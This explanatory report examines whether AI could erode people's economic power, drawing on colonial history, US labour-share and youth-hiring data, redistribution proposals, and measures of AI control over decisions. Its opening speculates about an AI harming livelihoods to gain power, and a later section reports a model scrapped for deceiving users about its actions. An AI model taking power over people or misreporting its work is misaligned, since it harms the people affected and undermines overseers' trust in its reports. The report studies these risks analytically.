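There is no documented case of an AI system damaging people's livelihoods to gain power over them. A system that did so now would also threaten its own supply of chips and electricity, which people produce. If it planned ahead, it would have a reason to protect people's capacity to produce them until machines could take over.

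### How far the colonial comparison holds

Colonial rulers usually needed the people they ruled, which limited the harm. Planters needed cane cutters, and the East India Company needed weavers. But an owner of fully automated farms and factories would lose no output if his neighbours were ruined.

This has a historical precedent in places where settlers wanted land and had other people to work it. In 1838 the American army drove about 16,000 Cherokee from their farms in the south-east, where white planters wanted to grow cotton with slave labour. By a common estimate, a quarter of the Cherokee died. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over their land, but neither Georgia nor President Andrew Jackson acted on the ruling. The Cherokee had productive farms and the law on their side, but they had no vote and the settlers did not need their labour.

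Rulers have also needed people to enforce their orders. Most of the soldiers who held India for Britain were Indian, and in 1857 many of them mutinied. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even the worst governments have had to keep enough soldiers and officials on their side. Automated weapons and surveillance could remove that need as well, and with it the fear of revolt that may have made some rulers of oil states generous.

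On the other hand, people today start from a much stronger position than freed slaves did in the West Indies. Most adults in rich democracies can vote, sue and join a union, and many own a home or have a pension. They can use these rights while their work is still needed. But these protections are very uneven. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth, and people in most other countries cannot vote where the leading AI companies are based.

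AI would also differ from earlier shocks by affecting more trades at once. A weaver who lost her customers could look for farm work. If AI displaces accountants, translators and programmers together, they will all be looking for the remaining jobs. But they can use AI themselves, whereas a smallholder could not use the planter's magistrate to his own advantage. An accountant who loses her job might start a firm and use AI for work she could never have afforded to hire people to do. She would be able to produce more than before, though she would depend on the company that supplied the AI.

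### Would new work, cheap goods, ownership or redistribution protect people?

History gives good reason to expect that new jobs will appear. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith argues that people have so far found new tasks faster than machines have taken over old ones. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old abilities. For example, writing instructions for an AI model combines deciding what one wants, typing, reading the result and judging it. Machines that could do each of these could do the new job too.

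Even when new jobs come, they may take decades. In Britain between about 1790 and 1830, output per worker grew quickly while real wages stagnated, a period that economic historians call Engels' pause. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note that handloom weavers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, and fear that AI could have the same effect.

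Some work might stay with people even if machines could do it. Korinek and Suh suggest societies could reserve jobs such as judge and priest for people, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. Restrepo thinks much of today's work, such as hospitality and live performance, may never be worth automating because computing power will have more important uses. He calls this only an "intriguing possibility", though Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated. In his model, such work pays less than the cost of the computing needed to replace it. Drago and Laine add that wanting human teachers won't keep them employed if nobody has a reason to pay for schools.

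Cheap goods would help people with low wages, as they do in the third row of Ana's table and as machine-made cloth did in India. But AI cannot make more land, so renters could have to pay more if land prices rose. Cheap goods also don't restore bargaining power, and even someone who can live comfortably on a very small income is in trouble if their only source of income stops.

If machines earn most of the income, people could live by owning them. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) doubts that this would last. He compares humanity to Europe's landed aristocrats, who held most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Factories replaced land as the most valuable capital, and much of the growth came from new firms that existing owners had no stake in. Landlords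 also could not tell how much a factory on their land would earn, so they could not charge rents high enough to capture all the profit.

Small losses of this kind compound. If existing owners lose 1 percent of their share of the economy's capital to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss per round is much larger, and that faster growth makes the rounds shorter. He also expects managers to have more say than shareholders, so people could lose control of companies run by AI while still legally owning them. They might still become far richer than they are now.

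An important difference is that when aristocrats lost their share, other people gained it. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to keep what they earn, and the law does not currently let them own property. Millidge proposes preventing AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. Without such systems, the more immediate danger is that a few people will own nearly everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* points out that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, while ordinary Americans could not do so through their retirement accounts.

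Governments could tax the owners and share out the money. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use, which they call a "token tax" after the small units of text that models process. At 10 percent, a company that charged a customer a dollar for AI output would owe ten cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and paying everyone a share of what it earns.

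*Gradual Disempowerment* objects that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. People who live on government payments are safe only as long as the government keeps supporting them, and it has less reason to do so once it no longer needs their taxes. It can also pressure them by threatening to stop the payments. American pensioners have defended their income by voting, but their country still depended on other people's work. Drago and Laine add that governments competing to attract AI companies may be reluctant to tax them, and that few would pay a basic income to foreigners. A legal right to a share of the machines' earnings might be harder to take away than a benefit, but people would still need courts willing to enforce it.

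## Which labour and income figures would show the erosion, and what do they say now?

American workers are getting the smallest share of national income on record, and employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do. But total employment is still growing, and the evidence on pay is mixed. AI has probably begun to close off entry-level jobs in some careers, but the figures do not show it taking away most people's ability to earn a living. They also cannot show whether anyone intends the losses, and each figure can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

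### The labour share

The labour share is workers' pay and benefits divided by the value of what the economy, or some part of it, produces. One of the two versions the US government publishes covers businesses outside farming and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay. In the spring of 2026 it fell to its lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

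The other version, from the Commerce Department, covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share of income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

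A falling labour share does not have to make workers poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers get 60 percent of it.

| | Output | Labour share | Workers get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Output doubles | 200 | 45% | 90 | 110 |
| Output grows by a fifth | 120 | 45% | 54 | 66 |

The share falls equally far in the last two rows, but workers gain half as much again in one and lose a tenth of their income in the other. Average hourly pay is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, so for small changes

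growth in hourly pay ≈ growth in output per hour + growth in the labour share

The labour share was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information, and has since fallen to 52.8 percent. Output per hour would have had to grow by 21 percent for average pay to stay the same despite that fall. At 2.1 percent a year, the average since 1947 according to Quartz (2026), that growth takes about nine years, and 26 years have passed. Average pay is therefore higher than in 2000, but the average includes executives and can rise when most people's pay does not.

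The same thing happened more recently. In preliminary figures reported by Indeed Hiring Lab, output per hour rose 2.9 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026 and real hourly pay rose 1.4 percent, while the labour share dropped to 54.1 percent. The government later revised that share to 53.7 percent. The revision was about as large as the share's average annual fall since 2000, which is a reason not to read much into one quarter.

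The US labour share began falling long before generative AI. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in November that it had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online lists weaker trade unions and factory work moving overseas among the causes. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share fell by 1.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). This is about one percentage point, more than twice the average yearly fall since 2000. AI may be contributing, but one year is a short period to judge from.

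AI investment can also lower the labour share without replacing any workers. In both versions of the share, the money companies need to replace old equipment counts as capital income. Data-centre chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a company that owns a lot of them has to earn a lot just to replace them. This reduces workers' share even though the owners cannot spend the money on themselves.

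A more basic weakness of the labour share, as a guide to workers' power, is that it does not measure whether employers could manage without them. Crane operators' wages are a tiny part of the value of the goods that pass through a port, but the port stops when they strike. Workers in Restrepo's AGI economy would have no such power, however well paid they were. A falling share is therefore more worrying when employers also seem to need fewer people.

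### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses payroll records from the company ADP. They follow a fixed set of American firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, using a measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues:

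exposure = share of tasks a language model could do in half the time + ½ × share it could do in half the time with extra software

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the others 110, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe young people's employment in exposed jobs as 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

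This gap comes from weaker hiring, not dismissals. Since 2022, young workers in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and departures have fallen at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Weaker hiring also matters for people who still have jobs, because their alternative is usually to work for another employer. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, similarly argued in an essay that tight job markets give workers options and better pay.

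The unemployment rate would miss much of this erosion. Official figures count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Suppose the firms in a city lay nobody off but cut graduate hiring from 100 a year to 80. Of the 20 who miss out, ten might find work in shops and restaurants and six might stay at university or give up looking, so unemployment would rise only by the four who keep searching.

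Something like this seems to be happening to American graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates from the degree subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 percent less. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates going into lower-paying industries, and an unemployment rate counts them as employed.

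Unemployment benefit records have a similar gap. People generally need a work history to claim, so graduates who have never found a job do not appear. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use insurance claims in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* to follow job losses related to AI. Their research has found some signs of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs, although in the national payroll data people have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs at every level of exposure.

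Across all ages, AI has not caused widespread job losses. Total employment in the ADP firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In a 2025 study from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how far the mix of occupations had shifted since ChatGPT's release. If 2 percent of workers moved from clerical work to nursing, for example, their index would rise by 2 points. They found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that some of the change had started before ChatGPT.

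The Yale and Stanford results are compatible. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP data, so even a large fall in their employment hardly affects the total. The Yale index also wouldn't change if a firm replaced its junior programmers with senior ones, because both have the same occupation.

Whether the 19 percent figure holds for the whole country is less certain. ADP's firms are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources' figures are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than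 20 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing *faster* in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey explain some of the difference. For now, the safer conclusion is that young people's employment is falling behind in exposed jobs in office industries, but not necessarily everywhere that AI could do the work.

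### White-collar jobs that never appeared

In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and the training organisation RAISE US estimated that workers of all ages would now hold 33.4 million white-collar jobs if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a story for the news site Axios, reported that the actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

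So fewer than half of the missing jobs were filled in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The trend predicted the other 800,000, but employers never created them, which is why the report says the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

An estimate like this depends heavily on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment without AI would have grown a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, perhaps because more people were retiring, the estimate of missing jobs would fall by almost 600,000. The report warns that higher interest rates and the end of a huge pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. RAISE US also has some stake in the subject, since about two dozen large companies and philanthropies back it to help workers train for an AI economy, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

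The figure of 700,000 lost jobs is the more reliable of the two because it does not depend on any trend. It suggests that the slowdown has spread beyond young people, but does not show how much of the slowdown AI caused.

### Pay in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but Edlich and Slok (2026) find a substantial one in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They work for the investment firm Apollo, and compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 to see whether pay changed course after 2023 in those where people use AI most. Real wage growth in these occupations fell by 6.7 percent relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at 28 billion dollars a year across 5.8 million workers, or about 4,800 dollars each.

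Apollo measures AI use with the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic samples conversations with its Claude models, matches them to the job tasks they resemble, and totals the results by occupation. It also separates conversations in which Claude does the task for the user from those in which it helps the user do it. The index measures what people actually do with AI, but it covers only one company's customers and its methods change. For example, Anthropic (2026) began taking larger samples and labelling what each conversation produced, so a difference between two releases may not reflect a change in how people work. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which could make studies easier to compare.

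Both studies show that total employment in exposed occupations has not collapsed. Their results on pay differ, which may be partly because they measure pay differently. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the well-paid office jobs that AI affects most. The payroll data also show slightly slower pay growth in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same firm.

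But the pattern in Apollo's results is odd. Service workers had the largest loss in pay, 24.3 percent, and the highest earners had no measurable loss, although programmers and other well-paid office workers were early and heavy users of AI. Low-paid Americans had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown may be a return to normal. The government's annual wage statistics for each occupation also pool three years of surveys, which makes it hard to date a sudden change.

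Average pay can rise because firms employ fewer young people. If a firm has five juniors on 50,000 dollars and five seniors on 100,000, average pay is 75,000. If two juniors leave and are not replaced, the average rises to 81,250, though nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked new hires separately and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young people's starting pay.

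Economic theory does not give a simple prediction either. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes the simple ones, the job requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and pay may rise, whereas taking the difficult ones lets more people do the job, and pay may fall. Employers are also reluctant to cut salaries, so pay could react years after hiring does. Stable pay today is therefore only weak evidence that AI leaves workers' bargaining position unchanged.

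### Income from work, the state and property

If AI made people dependent on redistribution, as *Gradual Disempowerment* warns, the share of household income from work would fall and the share from the state would rise.

The US government's measure of personal income adds up pay, business profits that go to individuals, rent, interest, dividends and government payments, including what the government pays hospitals on a patient's behalf. According to the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, government payments rose from about 8 percent of Americans' income in 1970 to about 18 percent in 2022. The share rose because the population aged and medical care became more expensive, and AI had almost nothing to do with it.

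A better indicator would measure reliance on the state among working-age households only. Population ageing should hardly affect it, whereas AI that replaced workers would increase it. Recessions also increase it, and so do new benefits, as the pandemic payments of 2020 and 2021 did on a large scale. A lasting rise while the economy was growing would be harder to explain without some loss of earning power.

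Income from property is harder to track. Personal income figures leave out gains on shares and houses, even after people sell them, and profits that companies keep. Property income is also very unequal, so a rising total could mean that most people are gaining another source of income or that a few rich people are getting richer. The income of the middle household would show which is happening.

How long a family could live on its savings is a better measure of its bargaining power. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey of American households, a little over half of adults said they had enough savings to cover three months' expenses. If their pay stopped, the others would have to accept a new job, or worse terms in their present one, within weeks.

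### Who is still learning the work

Drago and Laine's warning about companies that stop hiring juniors also applies to whole countries. The relevant national figures are enrolment in degrees and training courses, the number of entry-level jobs, and employers' spending on training. These measure whether people are acquiring skills, not whether people who rely on AI are losing skills they already have.

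Enrolment in computing has begun to fall. In the Computing Research Association's autumn 2025 survey of American university departments, most respondents reported fewer undergraduates than the year before. But students react to bad job markets whatever the cause. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science students at leading American departments fell by half between 2000 and 2007 and later rose far above its old level. Enrolment also changes slowly. Most people who graduated in 2026 chose their subject before or just as ChatGPT appeared.

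Job advertisements react faster. The Burning Glass report finds that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the rest of the economy. The decline is small, and employers sometimes advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

For now, firms may lose nothing by hiring fewer beginners. Employment has held up best among experienced people, whose knowledge comes from practice and is hard to write down. But if too few beginners gain the experience to replace them, a rise in experienced workers' pay could be an early sign of scarcity, even though it might look like evidence that AI is good for workers.

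### AI, interest rates or the pandemic?

ChatGPT appeared eight months after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, when technology companies were regretting having hired so many people during the pandemic. A graph that turns down in late 2022 therefore fits almost any explanation. But the explanations differ in what they predict about who loses work and when the job losses stop.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
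|---|---|
| AI | Jobs fall most where people use AI to do whole tasks, and go on falling in a strong economy as models improve |
| Interest rates | Industries that rely on borrowing, such as construction, lose most, and hiring recovers after rates come down |
| Correction after pandemic hiring | Occupations that grew most during the pandemic shrink most, and stop when they are back to their old level |
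| Offshoring and remote work | Firms hire abroad for the same roles, and jobs that someone has to do on the spot escape |
| Disrupted schooling | Employers avoid the students whose education the pandemic interrupted, and the gap closes as later classes graduate |

Interest rates are a poor explanation for the gap between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that aren't. Construction jobs, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates but hardly exposed to AI. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell short of the least exposed by 17.9 percentage points, and the shortfall is still 17.8 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and may miss how higher rates affected software firms, but the gap kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar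 and Chen argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment overall but do not explain why beginners in exposed jobs did so much worse.

A correction after the pandemic explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall brought it back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. A simple correction should have ended there, but relative employment dropped about another 17 points. The result hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded, so it does not depend on technology companies. However, Morgan Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have caused all of the deterioration.

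Researchers disagree more about the role of remote work. Jobs that people can do from home can often be done from another country, and beginners may learn less when they work apart from their colleagues. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weaker hiring of juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link with AI remained. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, which is evidence against offshoring as the whole explanation. A direct test would check whether the same firms are hiring in countries such as India or Poland, but American payroll data does not include those hires.

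Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the shortfall among young workers from 18 points to 9, and the smaller estimate is only borderline statistically significant. The 9-point estimate is better if graduates' jobs have suffered for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling, but if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and 18 is closer to the truth. AI-exposed jobs that need no degree have also declined, which poor university education cannot explain.

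The best evidence that AI is weakening employment growth among young workers is that the effect varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that this growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how often Claude does an occupation's tasks outright. Occupations where Claude mostly helps people had no such decline, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in them. Neither interest rates nor remote work would predict this difference. Young people in exposed jobs also did worst in the states that use Claude most, but those states have many technology firms, so they may also have had the biggest pandemic boom.

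None of this evidence is experimental, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not measuring AI's causal effect. AI probably caused some of the loss of entry-level office jobs, and the data are consistent with either a large or a fairly modest share.

A recovery in the job market would help show how much AI has contributed to the 19 percent gap. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) saw growing evidence of a recovery in September. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes updated payroll figures on its *Canaries dashboard*. If employers start hiring again but still pass over young programmers and customer service staff, it will be hard to blame interest rates or general caution. If young people's hiring in exposed jobs recovers too, AI's part was probably smaller than the gap suggests.

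## How can loss of economic control and dependence on AI be measured?

Nobody can yet measure how much of the economy AI systems control. Researchers have made more progress on narrower questions, such as who has the final say over a particular decision and whether doctors who use AI can still manage without it. Companies could also measure how much they depend on an AI supplier, though few publish anything about it.

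Hiring and income figures don't measure how much control people have over the economy or how much they depend on AI. Suppose everyone in a town receives $80,000 a year from companies that AI systems run. The income statistics would be the same whether the residents choose what the companies do or only receive the money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that people could keep their formal authority after losing their influence, and treats the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to reverse it. Measures should therefore cover what people can still decide and what they would lose if they stopped using AI.

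### AI's share of output, spending and decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the amount AI systems spend without human approval, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Official statistics don't include any of these.

AI's share of GDP is hard to define. National accounts divide most income between pay and profits, and they count income from AI in the profits of the companies that own or use it. Suppose a law firm charges a client 5,000 dollars for a contract. It pays 200 dollars for AI to draft it and 800 for a lawyer to check it, when a lawyer working alone would have cost 4,000. AI's share of the fee is 4 percent if we count what the firm paid for AI, and 64 percent if we count the 3,200 dollars of lawyers' work that AI replaced. Economists can estimate the first kind of share today by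 adding up what customers pay AI companies. But if AI gets cheaper, that share can fall even while firms use AI for more of their work.

Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires directors to be human, so a count of formal board decisions would include none by AI, even at a company whose board approved everything its software proposed. To measure AI's control over company decisions, researchers would have to choose a type of decision, such as closing a branch or refusing a loan, and find out who drew up the options and how often a person changed the outcome.

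Spending is easier to count because payments leave records. OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying 20 dollars a month on 2 December 2026. Access had previously cost 100 dollars a month. OpenAI says cheaper models made this change possible. The company tests Dots on chores such as ordering groceries and booking classes.

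Meta's assistant, Muse, competes with OpenAI's Dots. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This would require Meta to track what people buy through Muse, whether or not it publishes the total, and would give it a financial interest in which shops Muse uses.

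Even a complete total would be hard to interpret. Someone who tells an assistant to reorder the same coffee has already made the decision, while someone who gives it 3,000 dollars to furnish a flat has left it hundreds of choices. Automated trading programs have also placed most of the orders on American stock exchanges for years, without anyone approving each trade. Including them would make the total enormous and reveal little about households. A useful count would leave them out and record how much choice each user had delegated.

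The count should also come from banks and card companies rather than from the agents, which may misreport what they did. OpenAI scrapped a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Payment records would still miss delegated decisions that involve no payment. For example, when the journalist Casey Newton tested Dots, his assistant turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule.

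### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, use social choice theory in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. This theory studies how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle the matter, and it is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

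For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members from five. If AI systems hold *k* of the five seats, the number of all-human minimal coalitions is the number of ways to choose three from the remaining 5 − *k* members.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
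|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If a five-member committee decides by majority vote and has two AI members, its three people can pass anything they all agree on. Replacing one of those people with a third AI gives that power to the AI members, and the two remaining people can pass nothing without an AI's vote. In both cases, nine of the ten possible three-member majorities include both people and AIs, so someone who looked only at how often they share power would miss the most important change.

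The voting rule also matters. If four of the five members had to agree, two people could block any proposal even if AI systems held the other three seats. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. But people who can only block proposals cannot change a policy already in force, so a veto protects them less over time.

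In the model, people can lose control in three ways. In "human disenfranchisement", fewer people take part. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them because software now does their work, two people can settle what used to require three. "AI enfranchisement" gives AI systems votes, as in the table. With "agenda control", AI has no vote but shapes the options that voters see. If software rejects 37 of 40 bids for a contract before a human committee meets, all ten minimal coalitions are still human, but they can choose from only three bids.

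In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, since people wouldn't know about the options they never saw. If an AI shortlists bids for a committee, for example, an auditor could test for agenda control by adding some of the rejected bids to the shortlist and recording how often the committee prefers one of them.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end point, at which a single minimal coalition decides everything. This is alarming only if the coalition consists of AI systems or a very small number of people, since five people who must all agree also form a single minimal coalition.

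### Influence that a vote count misses

Counting coalitions does not show whom an AI member serves. If a company's founder controls how its three AI directors vote, the founder has the majority. The danger is then one person's power over everyone else, which needs different remedies from the danger of an AI system with its own goals. AI members may also be copies of one model that nearly always vote the same way, which would give them more power than the same number of independent members.

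Most economic decisions don't involve a vote. India's hand spinners lost their customers without any committee deciding that they should, and a vote count would not have shown the loss as it happened.

AI can also influence people who keep all the votes. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments in which people worked with partners over several rounds and had to judge which partners were AI. The AI agents drew people towards the agents' wording. A weaker model had much less influence because its wording was inconsistent from round to round, and the people then converged more with each other. People were less willing to adopt an expression if they thought it came from an AI, but more willing if it was close to what the group already used. An agent whose wording has been adopted by most of a group may therefore influence the rest more easily.

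Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. The override rate is easy to record but hard to interpret. If software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the person checking them overrides ten, she may have caught half the errors, or she may have reversed ten good recommendations and caught none. A better test would be to plant known errors and count how many she finds.

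Some medical researchers have run tests of this kind. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who diagnose patients with AI. People reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Wrong advice also misled doctors trained in how AI works. These studies were smaller or less rigorous than the trials that found benefits from AI, but they are a reason to doubt that a human signature on a decision means someone has checked it.

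Following good advice is not in itself a loss of control, however. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, distinguishes deference from disempowerment and does not treat deference as inherently harmful. Its larger concern is competition. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If such a team's work no longer reflects its human members' values but still outperforms everyone else's, employment figures will look healthy because people still hold the jobs.

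### The cost of losing a supplier

The number of suppliers is a natural place to start when measuring a company's dependence on an AI service, but it can mislead. Suppose a hospital group divides its AI work equally among four software vendors, and three of them use the same underlying model. The model's owner is then behind three-quarters of the work. Economists often convert unequal shares into an "effective number" of suppliers by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares:

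1 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6

The hospital group has four contracts but fewer than two effective suppliers. Even the independent vendor will not help much in an emergency unless it has enough computing power to take on the others' work.

How long it takes to switch matters as much as how many alternatives exist. A rough estimate of the damage from losing a supplier is

cost of moving + days needed to move × loss per day

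Suppose a payroll company would need 20 days and $300,000 to move to another AI service, and would lose $50,000 a day during the move. Losing its supplier would cost it $1.3 million, so it would rather pay any smaller one-off demand than leave. If it had already spent the $300,000 on setting up a second service and could switch in two days, a cut-off would cost it only $100,000 more. Like the home builder with a second willing lender, it would then be in a stronger position even if it never switched.

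A company can measure these numbers by moving some of its work to another supplier for a day and timing the switch. An estimate on paper is likely to be too low, because nobody knows which other systems rely on the service until it stops. There may be little time to find out, as when Anthropic suddenly cut Windsurf's access in 2025.

For personal assistants, the number of rivals may be a less useful measure of dependence. Someone who dislikes Dots can try Muse, or a similar assistant from the startup Instinct, but an assistant that knows a family's habits and has access to its bank, calendar and email is harder to replace than one the family signed up for last week. Regulators could ask volunteers to move everything to a rival and measure how long the new assistant takes to become as useful as the old one.

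### How much public revenue comes from work

*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI could come to fund governments much as oil funds a rentier state. Most governments already publish enough data to estimate roughly how much they still rely on taxing people's work.

In the 2024 fiscal year, about 49 percent of US federal revenue came from personal income tax, 35 percent from payroll taxes and 11 percent from taxes on company profits. Payroll taxes fall on work, while income tax also falls on dividends and gains from selling shares. Wages are about two-thirds of the income that Americans report. If they also yield about two-thirds of the income tax, about 68 percent of federal revenue comes from people's work. This estimate is approximate because tax rates differ between people and kinds of income.

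The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on work can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The tariffs that the United States introduced in 2025 lowered it by raising more money from imports. An aging population can also lower it, since pensioners pay tax mostly on income from other sources.

A fall in the government's reliance on workers isn't always bad for people either. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would raise money to help workers who lose their jobs, but it would also make the government less reliant on those who still have jobs. This doesn't make the tax a mistake, because if AI replaces workers, the government will lose their taxes anyway. But a country that adopts it would need to protect its citizens' influence in some other way.

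### Can people still do the work unaided?

Dependence on AI can grow without anyone losing a skill. Suppose two accountants can each prepare 10 tax returns a day, and 30 after their firm buys an AI system. A year later the system fails. One accountant goes back to 10 a day, but the other manages only 6. Their output has fallen by 20 and 24 returns a day, so both now depend heavily on the system. Only the second accountant has become less productive without AI than she was before, and the firm could find this out only by measuring her unaided work.

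*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a similar comparison for someone who takes advice from an AI. Its index is

what the person could have attained alone − what they can expect to attain after relying on the adviser

A positive result means that the person would have done better without the AI. The index measures the outcomes with and without the AI against the goals the person had at the start. Otherwise an adviser could appear harmless just by persuading people to want less, as in Emerson's cost reduction. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI, so the best available substitute is to test people's unaided work before and after they start using it.

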